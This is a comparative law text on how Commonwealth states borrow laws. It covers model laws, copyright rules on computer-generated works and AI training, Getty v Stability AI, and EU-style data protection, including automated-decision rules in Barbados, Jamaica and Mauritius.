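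### How Commonwealth countries keep borrowing

A state that copies a Commonwealth statute can also use the cases that interpret the original. The standard annotated edition of Malaysia's securities law refers readers to the matching Australian sections and the commentary on them. English judges sometimes borrow from other Commonwealth courts too. In *Martin v Watson* (1995), a malicious prosecution case, the House of Lords followed those courts' decisions because no English authority prevented it.

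This advantage disappears if lawyers cannot get the books. In 1990 Nigeria replaced the British wording of the shareholder remedy with its own list of forbidden conduct. Its law reform commission explained that English sources on the old wording were becoming harder to find in Nigeria.

Drafters and advisers also move between countries. J. C. Finemore, who drafted uniform legislation in Australia, helped write the Malaysian Act that Singapore then copied. Two Canadians led Hong Kong's review of its company law in 1997, with advice from David Goddard, who had helped draft New Zealand's. Advisers tend to recommend the law they know, even when it does not fit the country. French consultants, for instance, gave notaries a role in the company law of Laos, which had no notaries.

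The Commonwealth Secretariat makes some of this borrowing official by publishing model laws. In 2019, Commonwealth law ministers discussed how to regulate virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. By 2022 the matter was urgent for many of them because the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, wanted countries to supervise the businesses that trade these assets. *The Commonwealth Model Law on Virtual Assets* (2024) explains in its foreword that most members could not afford to develop a framework alone, so ministers invited the Secretariat to explore a model law.

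Fourteen experts wrote it without pay. Eight came from Australia and Canada, and three from small jurisdictions (two from Mauritius and one from Bermuda). Officials from 13 member countries, including Guyana, Malta, Saint Lucia and Vanuatu, advised them, as did officials from Togo, a French-speaking member of OHADA that joined the Commonwealth only in 2022. The foreword refers to keeping common-law systems consistent, but the network already extended beyond the common law.

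Experts built the Commonwealth model law on virtual assets around FATF's standards, including the "travel rule", which requires businesses to identify the sender and recipient of a transfer. Each country can choose its own regulator and either pass a separate Act or amend existing laws. Ministers received the draft in Zanzibar in March 2024 and, according to *Honorary Life President R. Santhanakrishnan reports on the Commonwealth Law Ministers meeting*, left members free to use it. At the launch in July 2024, 19 countries were using the text to draft or amend their laws, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *New Commonwealth model law to help countries regulate virtual assets* (2024), though some of those projects may never have become law.

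The model law on digital trade took a less formal route. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Law Ministers encouraged to enable move to paperless trade* (2024) records that a working group on trade law presented its plans at the same Zanzibar meeting. The Secretariat then developed the text with industry. *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) replaces a 2002 model law on electronic transactions. It combines several newer texts from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, so that an electronic document such as a bill of lading can have the same legal force as a paper one. Under one section, anyone interpreting the law must consider its international origin and the need to apply it uniformly, which gives judges good reason to read foreign decisions from any legal family.

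*Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, in the Canadian legal magazine *Slaw*, says the Commonwealth formally adopted the model law in September 2025. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth launches model law to unlock growth in digital trade* (2025) describes only a launch in Jamaica, with support from individual ministers. One of them, Konris Maynard, said St Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, would be the first Caribbean country to pilot the law.

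A model law on military justice for states with small armed forces followed the full procedure more closely. Ministers asked for it in 2022, experts and then government representatives worked on the principles behind it, and ministers adopted it in Fiji in February 2026, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Law Ministers endorse Military Justice Principles and Model Law* (2026). The Secretariat now offers to help members enact it, and has other model texts on subjects including computer crime, data protection and AI.

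Nobody appears to have published a count of the states that enacted the Commonwealth's 2002 model law on electronic transactions. Slaw reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the UNCITRAL model law on which it is based, but that total is weak evidence of the Commonwealth version's influence. It includes countries outside the Commonwealth, as well as Canada's provinces, most of which worked from a Canadian uniform Act of 1999.

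### Telling copying from coincidence

To decide whether one state copied another's law, it helps to check for shared wording and a stated source, look at the timing, and consider whether another explanation fits the facts equally well.

Shared wording is the strongest evidence of copying when it is unusual. Any two company laws will mention directors and shares, but the wrong section number in Singapore's law almost certainly came from the Australian text.

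The most direct evidence that a law was borrowed is a stated source, such as a drafting report that names the foreign Act. But governments do not always name their sources, and a minister may cite a prestigious foreign law to win support for a policy chosen for other reasons.

A country can only copy a rule from a place that had it first, but published dates can mislead. Malaysia and Singapore copied their 1973 insider-trading bans from an earlier provision in the Australian state of Victoria. One data set did not count that provision as an insider-trading law, so it recorded the two countries as banning insider trading well before the UK in 1980 and Australia in 1991.

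The main rival explanation is that several states responded separately to the same event or pressure. Countries as different as Ecuador, Germany, Ghana and Jamaica all adopted insider-trading laws around the early 1990s, perhaps because computers had made suspicious trades easier to spot. Two states may also have copied a third text. The Commonwealth's definition of a virtual asset is almost the same as FATF's, so two Caribbean states with identical definitions may have taken them from either text without looking at each other's laws.

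## What happened when Commonwealth countries copied British copyright law?

Most of the Commonwealth got its copyright law from a single British statute, and governments have since had more than a century to keep, update or replace it. AI now raises two questions that lawmakers did not face when they wrote the statute: who owns what a machine produces, and whether a company may copy books and pictures to train one.

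### One statute for an empire

In 1910 delegates from the self-governing dominions (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Newfoundland and South Africa) met in London to discuss copyright. Arthur Berriedale Keith, a Colonial Office lawyer, reported their resolutions in *Responsible Government in the Dominions* (1912). The delegates saw an "urgent need" for a new and uniform law. They wanted each dominion's legislature to be able to change the shared Act, but changes of substance would apply only to works by that dominion's residents or works first published there. Keith noted that a dominion would lose its rights in the rest of the empire, except any the Crown granted by order, if it neither adopted the Act nor passed a substantially identical one.

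The *Copyright Act 1911* followed most of this plan. It applied automatically to colonies such as Hong Kong and Barbados. Under section 25 (Irish Statute Book, *Copyright Act, 1911*), it applied to a self-governing dominion only if the dominion's legislature adopted it. The legislature could then change only procedure, remedies and whatever local circumstances required. Section 26 let the dominion repeal the Act at any time. Australia adopted it in 1912, and New Zealand passed its own version in 1913. Both could have refused, but their writers and publishers would have been at a disadvantage in the British market.

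Some former British territories kept the Act long after Britain replaced it in 1956. Singapore applied it until 1987, 22 years after independence, and Israel, which inherited it from the British Mandate in Palestine, kept it until 2008. India, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa wrote their own statutes in the 1950s and 1960s, but took much of the content from Britain's 1956 Act.

The 1911 Act made it an infringement to import a work for sale if the importer knew that making it locally would have infringed copyright. The rule was meant to keep out cheap foreign reprints. Britain, Australia, Hong Kong and New Zealand all still have a version of it, and Britain's version became the main issue in the country's first big court case about AI training.

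### Who owns what a computer makes?

Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as the author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the trade secretary, Lord Young, told Parliament that this was the world's first copyright legislation to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Ministers wanted people to invest in AI "with confidence". They were also thinking of weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists.

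Five other jurisdictions soon had a similar clause. India and South Africa are useful comparisons, though they are not small states.

| Jurisdiction | Year | Who counts as the author | Other differences from the British text |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1992 | The person who made the necessary arrangements, in the British phrase | Also covers computer programs |
| New Zealand | 1994 | The same phrase | None of substance |
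| India | 1994 | "the person who causes the work to be created" | Does not define "computer-generated" |
| Hong Kong | 1997 | The same phrase | None of substance |
| Ireland | 2000 | The same phrase | The work's author "is not an individual"; copyright lasts 70 years from lawful publication |

"Arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" is such an odd phrase that four legislatures are very unlikely to have arrived at it separately. Only India's drafters reworded it, using "causes" instead, and their version may produce different results. A person who types a request into an image generator clearly "causes" the picture, but it is less clear that this person made the necessary arrangements, since the developer spent far more time and money on them.

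Places that rewrote their copyright law soon after 1988 adopted the clause, while those that had done so earlier did not. Australia's Act dates from 1968. Singapore based its 1987 Act on Australia's, a year before the British clause existed, and did not add one when it rewrote the Act in 2021. The UK government lists Singapore among the countries with similar protection, but this looks like a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2011, in a dispute about a horse-racing magazine, that a literary work needs a human author. An Australian appeal court had reached much the same result in 2010, when it refused Telstra copyright in its telephone directories because software had done most of the compiling.

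Hardly anyone has gone to court over the clause. The main English case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned a coin-operated pool game whose program drew each frame as the player aimed and struck the ball. The judge held that the frames' author was the man who had designed the game and written its program, and that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour. The UK government nevertheless thinks that with a general-purpose AI the author will usually be the user who wrote the prompt. The two views are compatible, because the game's designer had decided in advance what every ball and table would look like, while the developer of an image generator does not know what its customers will ask for. But nobody has tested the point in court, and the UK government describes the foreign versions of the clause as largely untested too.

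In India the issue came before the Copyright Office rather than a court. In 2020 the office registered the picture *Suryast* with an AI program, RAGHAV, and its owner as co-authors. A year later it sent a notice withdrawing the registration. The Indian clause would have allowed a simpler application, in the owner's name alone.

### The clause and the meaning of "original"

Section 9(3) has a problem that did not exist in 1988. Copyright protects only original works. English judges used to find a work original if its author had put enough skill, labour and judgement into it. European Union law later required a work to be the author's "own intellectual creation" and to express free and creative choices. Britain kept that test after Brexit, and the Court of Appeal applied it in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023). The clause therefore covers only works that have no human author but still show an author's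 personal touch. The UK government doubts that a court would read the clause as having no effect, since Parliament plainly meant it to have one, but the government cannot tell what an original work by a machine would be.

The same clause may work better in some of the countries that copied it. New Zealand and Hong Kong were never subject to EU law, and New Zealand's Supreme Court described the threshold for originality as low in *Henkel v Holdfast* (2006). A New Zealand judge could probably find enough skill and labour in setting up a program to meet it. Ireland is worse placed than Britain, because the European test still binds its courts and an Irish government cannot repeal it. The UK government thinks purely AI-generated work is unlikely to get copyright in the EU, which would leave the Irish clause with very little effect.

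In March 2026 the UK government proposed to remove section 9(3), while continuing to monitor whether anyone uses it. In its consultation, 78% of the people who answered the relevant questions online opposed keeping the clause. Most respondents came from the creative industries, so this figure may not reflect wider opinion, but AI companies offered the clause little support either. OpenAI expected its removal to have no effect, because the company claims no copyright in what its models produce. Copyright would still protect works that people make with AI's help, as well as sound recordings and films however they are made. Section 9(3) remains law until Parliament passes an Act repealing it.

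British repeal would change nothing in the other statutes, but their judges would get no new English decisions on the clause. A New Zealand court hearing its first case would have a 2006 judgment about a pool game and an official British report explaining why the clause makes little sense. New Zealand could follow Britain and repeal its clause, or write its own definition of who made the arrangements. In 2024 Hong Kong's government proposed to leave its clause as it was. This does little harm while nobody relies on the clause, though more people may try now that anyone can produce a saleable picture in seconds. The investment that Lord Young hoped for did not depend on the clause. The UK government points out that the United States and China have no such protection and attract more AI investment than Britain.

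### Copying to train AI

A company that trains an AI model copies enormous numbers of texts and images so that software can find patterns in them. Copyright law calls this text and data mining. Each copy needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies.

Since 2014, British copyright law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, and publishers cannot forbid this by contract. The exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company building a commercial chatbot cannot rely on it.

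Singapore wrote a much broader rule into section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021. It allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, such as training it to recognise images (the Act's own illustration). Commercial firms may use the exception, and contracts cannot exclude it. The copier must have lawful access to the work, so getting round a paywall is not allowed. The copier may not use the copies for anything else, and may share them only to let others check the results or collaborate on the research. The exception does not cover someone who knowingly relies on pirated copies. Copyright owners receive no payment and cannot opt out. The closest earlier model for such a broad rule came from Japan, a civil-law country, in 2018.

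Singapore also has a general fair use defence, which came from the United States. Commonwealth countries traditionally allow "fair dealing", which excuses copying only for listed purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. American fair use has no closed list. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original.

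Singapore changed its copyright law because of a trade agreement it signed with the United States in 2003. The agreement required Singapore to extend copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death and to protect digital locks, but not to adopt fair use. Parliament added fair use in 2004, and this is usually explained as a way to give users something in return for the stronger rights. Drafters took the four American factors for judging fair use and added a fifth, from Australian law, on whether the user could have bought the work at an ordinary price. The 2021 Act dropped the Australian factor and adopted the American name, "fair use".

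Australia signed a similar agreement with the United States in 2004 and also lengthened its copyright term. It considered fair use but adopted only narrow new exceptions, including one for parody and one for recording television to watch later. American pressure therefore explains why both countries strengthened copyright, but not why only Singapore also adopted fair use. Israel adopted the four fair use factors in 2007 without such an agreement.

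A country that borrows an open rule must also deal with the unsettled case law behind it. On 29 September 2026 a US appeal court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Thomson Reuters material (*Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, MediaPost, 2026). The ruling may not apply to every chatbot, because Ross's service competed with the one it had copied from. But an AI developer in Singapore that relied only on fair use would still have reason to worry. Section 244 gives it a safer defence, because a judge can apply it without weighing the American fair use factors.

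Singapore's gains are harder to identify. The UK government expects permissive copyright law to attract some model development, but it found limited evidence on how much investment a change in British law would bring. Section 244 has been in force since 2021 but has not brought Singapore a leading AI developer. Electricity, chips and capital probably matter more than copyright law. Still, smaller firms and research institutes in Singapore can train models with less legal risk than those in New Zealand, which has neither fair use nor an exception for data mining.

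Britain has no newer rule for the countries that used to copy its law. In December 2024 its government consulted on four options and preferred a broad exception from which copyright owners could opt out, much as EU law allows. Most of the 11,520 respondents rejected that option. The creative industries said an opt-out would be impractical, and some in the AI sector said the rule would still be stricter than those of competing countries. By March 2026 the government no longer preferred this option and had not chosen another. Ireland, Malta and Cyprus already had to adopt the European exceptions because they are EU members.

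### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

Copyright is territorial, so a British claim about copying needs copying that took place in Britain. In the High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty, which licenses photographs, alleged that Stability AI had used millions of its pictures to train an image generator called Stable Diffusion. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, so it abandoned that claim. It also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. The judge, Joanna Smith, later added wording to the court's order to make clear that she had not ruled on the training claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The court therefore did not approve AI training, although newspapers could easily give that impression.

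That left the import rule, which Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* sets out. Nobody may import an "article" into the UK, or deal in one, if they know or have reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An infringing copy includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty argued that people in Britain were downloading the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. If Stability had made the weights in Britain, it would have copied Getty's photographs there.

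The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that the model's weights never had. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, she wrote that the weights "are not themselves an infringing copy" because they are the product of patterns the model learned. Getty won only a limited finding on trade marks.

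In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal does not include the abandoned training claim.

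The result will be persuasive authority in other countries with a version of the 1911 rule. It matters more to them than to Britain, because leading AI companies train their models abroad and the import rule may be the only way a small state's copyright law can reach that training. The wording varies, though. Hong Kong's definition starts from "a copy of a work", which supports the British judge's reading more directly than the British text does. New Zealand's rule covers an imported "object" and depends on whether the importer would have infringed copyright by making it in New Zealand, so a judge there could more easily depart from that reading.

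Even a victory for Getty would have limits. Stability released its model for anyone to download, but a company that keeps its model on American servers and sells access over the internet may not be importing anything. The import rule also depends on the receiving state's own exceptions, because the test is whether the copying would have infringed if done locally. If Hong Kong allowed commercial data mining, as its government has proposed, importing a model trained within the terms of that exception would probably not infringe.

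Each side in the Getty case had spent more than £7 million by December 2025, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). Few photographers or publishers in a small state could pay for a case like this, so they will depend on cases that others bring.

### Australia without a British model

Australia, with about 27 million people, is included here only as a comparison. It has had to consider how copyright should apply to AI without a British answer to copy. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, set out three options, including a fair dealing exception for data mining, according to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*. The government rejected the exception that October. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said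 the government had no plans to weaken copyright for the sake of AI. She asked an expert group to consider a paid licensing scheme instead.

In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that AI companies including Anthropic were offering to invest billions of dollars in data centres in exchange for a copyright exemption. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, however, Anthropic had not asked for an exemption but wanted certainty, and had trouble finding and licensing from large numbers of small copyright owners. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist controls its use, including the price, and that "Anything less, is theft". He promised legislation in early 2027.

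Two months later Senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation papers that seemed to conflict with this. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the papers' two proposals. One would let AI companies train on any unprotected Australian material once they had made deals with enough copyright owners. The other would let organisations of copyright owners license work by people who had never joined them. Under either proposal, creators who objected would have to protect their work digitally. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal spokesperson, called this a data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government replied that it was still consulting.

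Cash's description fits the first proposal better than the second, in which companies would at least need a licence. But both would reverse the usual rule that copying without permission is unlawful unless an exception covers it. International publishers made the same objection in October, when the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups wrote to Albanese that the plans would be an exception in all but name. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), another industry group, wrote in November that the options included quotas of licences and statutory licensing, under which the law permits the copying and requires payment. No draft bill had appeared by then.

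Both letters come from organisations that would lose money, as do the complaints from the other side. OpenAI's vice-president for global policy reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training models in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, accused AI firms of using their size to press governments to give up payment "one country at a time". Anthropic has signed up for part of a planned data centre in Queensland, which it is expected to use to run its models rather than train them. So some of the investment can arrive without a change in the law, and Australia would mainly gain model training from the change.

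If Australia legislates in 2027, New Zealand and the Pacific states will again have a Commonwealth law to copy. They would have to consider whether its terms suit them, since Australia can offer land, energy and a large market in return for payments to its artists, while Samoa has much less to offer.

### How the theories fare

Watson expected private law to transfer easily between countries, and the clause on computer-generated works did. Four legislatures kept its key phrase almost word for word, although hardly any local author or company had the problem it addressed. His prediction fits AI training less well. Countries whose copyright law descends from the same 1911 Act now have a British rule for researchers, an American defence plus a permissive exception in Singapore, and European rules in Ireland, Malta and Cyprus.

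Differences in organised power, the subject of Kahn-Freund's question, explain much of that split. Musicians, publishers and news companies helped to stop a broad exception in Britain and made one politically difficult in Australia. Their counterparts in Singapore had less influence over a government that wanted technology investment, though confirming this would require a study of how section 244 passed. Foreign AI companies also had power in Australia because they could train their models elsewhere.

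Legrand predicted that local judges would give the same words new meanings, but there are too few judgments to tell whether he was right. The clearest change of meaning took place in Britain, where a European test of originality unsettled a clause that had been law for years. Teubner expected this kind of change when a legal system takes in a foreign concept, but here the clause kept more of its original meaning in New Zealand and Hong Kong, which had copied it, than in Britain.

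Berkowitz and colleagues' account implies that a copied law will go unused if nobody locally wanted it. The clause did go unused in the countries that copied it, but it was also barely used in Britain, where Parliament had written it for British companies. Its foreign origin therefore cannot explain the disuse.

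## How did European data protection law reach common-law states?

Commonwealth countries got their copyright law from Britain, but many of them copied their data protection law from the European Union. This is the clearest exception to the pattern of laws spreading within legal families. In company law, for example, Spamann found no sign that common-law countries had borrowed from civil-law ones. The common law offered little to draw on for data protection and, as Greenleaf notes in *Model provisions for data protection in Commonwealth countries*, traditionally gave people no right to sue for an invasion of privacy. European countries had started legislating in the 1970s, and the EU later gave its law a reach beyond its borders that company law never had.

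### How adequacy works

The EU's 1995 data protection directive required member states to stop companies from sending personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, to countries that did not protect it adequately. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept this restriction. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift it by issuing an adequacy decision, a formal finding that a country protects data well enough. Jersey has such a decision, so a French bank can send its customers' records to a firm there as freely as to one in Lyon.

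Without an adequacy decision, the bank and the foreign firm can sign the Commission's standard clauses. Since the EU Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling in 2020, they must also check that the foreign country's laws do not make those clauses ineffective. A multinational has lawyers to do this, but a small payroll company in Barbados may not, and may lose the client to a competitor in an approved country. A government whose firms depend on European clients has a commercial reason to seek a decision, and the easiest way to persuade the Commission is to enact rules that its officials already know.

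The gains from adequacy may be considerable. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) cites a study in which digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries that obtained it. Bhatti, who writes for a think tank opposed to EU-style rules, calls the arrangement "regulatory imperialism".

*Harmonising Data Protection Legislation across the Commonwealth Caribbean* (Collins, 2025) reports that in *Schrems II* the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a country's protection was "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and said that it need not be identical. A state could therefore meet the test without copying EU law, if it had the drafters to write its own.

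### What the Commission examines

Under the GDPR, the Commission must consider a country's respect for human rights and the rule of law, its data protection rules, and its rules on sending the data on elsewhere. It must also check that an independent regulator exists and enforces the law in practice, and that police and intelligence agencies cannot access the data too easily. It must review each decision at least every four years.

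In the first review, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) kept all eleven adequacy decisions made under the old directive. Argentina and Canada are the only large countries among the eleven. The others are New Zealand, Israel, Switzerland, Uruguay, Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, each with about 10 million people or fewer. Bhatti counted 16 decisions in force in January 2026, and most of the later ones went to large economies such as Japan and Britain.

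Of the places that copied EU data protection law, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man had the most to lose and copied it fastest and most completely. They are Crown dependencies, self-governing islands that belong to the British Crown but not to the United Kingdom. None has many more than 100,000 people, all three live largely on financial services, and each had an EU adequacy decision by 2008. When the EU replaced its directive with the GDPR, they replaced their laws too. Jersey and Guernsey passed statutes that follow the GDPR closely and brought them into force on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The Isle of Man made an order that applies the GDPR's own text, with adjustments, as Manx law.

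New Zealand also has an EU adequacy decision, but its statute is very different. In 2010 it amended its Privacy Act so that the Privacy Commissioner could stop foreign data from passing through the country to places with weaker rules, and the European Commission issued its decision in 2012. The Privacy Act 2020 added a duty to report serious data breaches, stricter rules on sending data overseas and a power for the Commissioner to order compliance. But it has no general right against automated decisions, and its criminal fines are capped at NZ$10,000, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

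After the 2024 review, the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, said that the eleven jurisdictions had brought their regimes "into line with ours", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces extension of its adequacy decisions for transfer of data*. That overstates New Zealand's alignment, since its law lacks several of the GDPR's best-known features. The Commission accepted the law anyway, and the regulator's long record probably helped.

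### Counting the laws

Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has tracked the spread of data privacy laws for many years, counted 172 countries with one by March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted such laws since Sweden passed the first in 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Twelve countries adopted their first in 2023 and 2024, but in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts 179 out of 240 in *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* because it includes territories as well as states.

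These totals do not show where the laws came from, so in 2012 Greenleaf listed ten elements that European instruments required and the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines did not. They included an independent regulator, limits on data exports, extra protection for sensitive data and limits on automated decisions. The 33 non-European laws that Greenleaf checked contained about seven of the ten on average.

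The measure predates the GDPR and covers only what the statutes say, so a country whose law had never come into force could still score well. It also does not distinguish countries that copied from Brussels from those that copied another country that had already done so. The British Virgin Islands, which took its company law from Delaware, followed the indirect route. Its *Data Protection Act 2021* lists seven principles, from a "General Principle" to an "Access Principle", with the same names and order as those in Malaysia's Act of 2010. Antigua and Barbuda's Act of 2013 has nearly the same headings. Both used a text from another common-law country instead of the EU's.

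### Barbados, Jamaica and Mauritius

Caribbean states had a second reason to legislate. In 2008 they signed a trade agreement with the EU that, as Collins explains, required them to pass data protection laws. Most did so in the following years, which looks like mild coercion. But the agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bahamas and Saint Vincent had already passed privacy laws in 2003. The Bahamian regulator later described its country's Act as a first step towards an adequacy decision, but no Caribbean state has one yet.

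Barbados (about 280,000 people), Jamaica (about 2.8 million) and Mauritius (about 1.3 million) passed data protection laws within three years of one another. Barbados and Jamaica are common-law countries, and Mauritius has a mixed legal system.

| | Mauritius | Barbados | Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | December 2017 | August 2019 | July 2020 |
| Began to apply | January 2018 | March 2021, except for registration | Regulator's office in December 2021, most duties in 2023 |
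| Main sources | The GDPR, including an early draft | The GDPR and Britain's 1998 Act | Britain's 1998 Act, with additions from the GDPR |
| Regulator | Already existed | Commissioner appointed in 2021 | Some enforcement powers not in force by March 2026 |
| Highest general fine | 200,000 rupees (under US$5,000) | BB$500,000 (US$250,000) | 4% of a company's worldwide turnover |

Mauritius brought its Act into force in 24 days. It had passed its first data protection law in 2004, so it already had a regulator, and companies knew the basic duties. This fits Berkowitz and colleagues' argument that a transplant works better where people know its principles, although a statute can come into force quickly and still have little effect. The Act gives the Commissioner only "such public officers as may be necessary", with no guaranteed staff or budget.

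Barbados took 19 months to bring its data protection act into force, except for six sections that were still not in force in 2025. These sections require companies to register with the Commissioner and keep their entries up to date. The EU dropped general registration when it wrote the GDPR, but registration was central to the British Data Protection Act 1998, which Barbados also drew on.

Barbados's data protection bill (Barbados Parliament, 2019) combines text from the British Data Protection Act 1998 and the GDPR. Both laws allow a company to use personal data without consent for its "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests outweigh them. The bill includes this ground twice, once in the wording of each law. It forbids public authorities to rely on the GDPR version, but an authority could try to rely on the British one. Two other sections require companies to tell people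 about any "adequacy decision by the Commission", though the bill does not define any Commission. The drafters may have meant the Commissioner, or they may have overlooked a reference to the European Commission.

Jamaica has been the slowest to enforce its law, although its highest fine matches the GDPR's percentage. The Act's first sections and the regulator's office started in December 2021, and most of the duties on companies followed in 2023. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) reports that almost six years after the Act became law, the Information Commissioner's investigative arm was incomplete and some of its enforcement powers had not started. The Commissioner had spent two years urging companies to register but had taken no action against any that did not.

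The Jamaican Act has a British structure, and its eight "standards" correspond to the eight principles of Britain's 1998 Act. Collins writes that it closely resembles the GDPR, which is true of the fine and of the duty to report data breaches within 72 hours. But as Chambers' *A snapshot of the Data Protection Act* points out, it puts no duties on data processors (firms that handle data on another company's behalf) and gives people no right to be forgotten. European law reached Jamaica mainly through its legal family, in the form that Britain gave it when it carried out the 1995 directive.

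Several other Caribbean states have laws that hardly operate. In Collins's survey of 12 jurisdictions, only the Bahamas had put its law fully into force. Trinidad and Tobago passed an Act in 2011 but has no regulator, and nothing suggests that Saint Vincent's Act of 2003 ever took effect. Collins blames limited resources for much of this. The Commission examines enforcement as well as wording, so enacting the text is not enough for adequacy.

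### An AI rule that nobody chose as one

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. The idea comes from a French law of 1978, which the 1995 directive extended to the whole EU. Section 18 of the Barbados bill copies Article 22 almost word for word, with a few important changes.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Barbados, section 18 |
|---|---|---|
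| The right | No decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal or similarly significant effects | The same words |
| Exceptions | The decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | The same, with "any enactment" replacing EU or national law |
| Minimum safeguards | A human must be able to intervene, and the person may state a view "and to contest the decision" | A human must be able to intervene, and the person may "express his opinion or object to the decision" |
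| Sensitive data | Allowed with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest | Allowed only in the public interest |

The last row may have the largest practical effect. In Barbados, "sensitive personal data" includes financial records, which the GDPR does not treat as a special category. A bank whose software refuses a loan because of the applicant's financial history is therefore using sensitive data. Read literally, section 18 forbids this even if the applicant has agreed, unless the bank can show a public interest. This makes the Barbadian rule stricter than the European one for automated lending, perhaps by accident, since the definition and the right are in different parts of the bill.

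Mauritius changed more of the GDPR's text. Section 38 of its *Data Protection Act 2017* requires "suitable measures" to protect people but leaves out the right to human intervention. Two of its subsections, on sensitive data and on what companies must tell people, closely follow the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR, which EU legislators later rewrote. The Mauritian drafters probably began work before the final text existed.

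Jamaica's clause on automated decisions comes from Britain's 1998 Act. Under the British clause, *Rights in relation to automated decision-taking*, a person had to write to a company to prevent such decisions. If the person did not write, the company could make an automated decision but had to tell them, and they then had 21 days to ask it to reconsider. Article 22 of the GDPR instead puts the burden on the company, which must justify the automated decision whether or not anyone objects. Uganda and Tanzania, both much larger Commonwealth countries than Jamaica, also have close versions of the British clause in Uganda's *Data Protection And Privacy Act* (2019) and Tanzania's *Personal Data Protection Act*.

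These parliaments were passing privacy laws, and none of the three clauses mentions AI, but they apply to software that rejects job applicants or sets credit limits by itself. The EU AI Act later classed both uses as high-risk. An employer in Bridgetown who lets a chatbot reject applicants already needs a legal ground for it and must give them a way to reach a human. The clauses do not cover how a company trains or tests a model, and they apply only if the machine decides alone. In the *Schufa* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice interpreted "alone" broadly, holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Courts in Barbados could follow that ruling but would not be bound by it.

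No court or regulator in the three countries appears to have published a decision under these clauses. In Jamaica, Chambers describes privacy litigation as "in its infancy" and finds no official guidance on personal data in AI systems. In Barbados, the Commissioner can impose penalties of up to BB$50,000 for breaches of certain sections, but not section 18, which covers automated decisions. For an unlawful automated decision, the Commissioner would have to serve an enforcement notice and see whether the company complied.

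Mauritius gives its regulator the most extensive powers. The Commissioner must examine any proposal for automated decision-making that could harm people's privacy and ensure that it does as little harm as possible. The wording closely follows a duty that Australia's Privacy Act 1988 gave its commissioner, with "automated decision making" added. Companies must also assess the risks before they use automated profiling to make important decisions, and consult the Data Protection Office if the risk is high. The office must forbid any plan that breaks the Mauritian Act, so on paper a country of 1.3 million people can stop an AI system before anyone uses it.

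### The Commonwealth's model provisions

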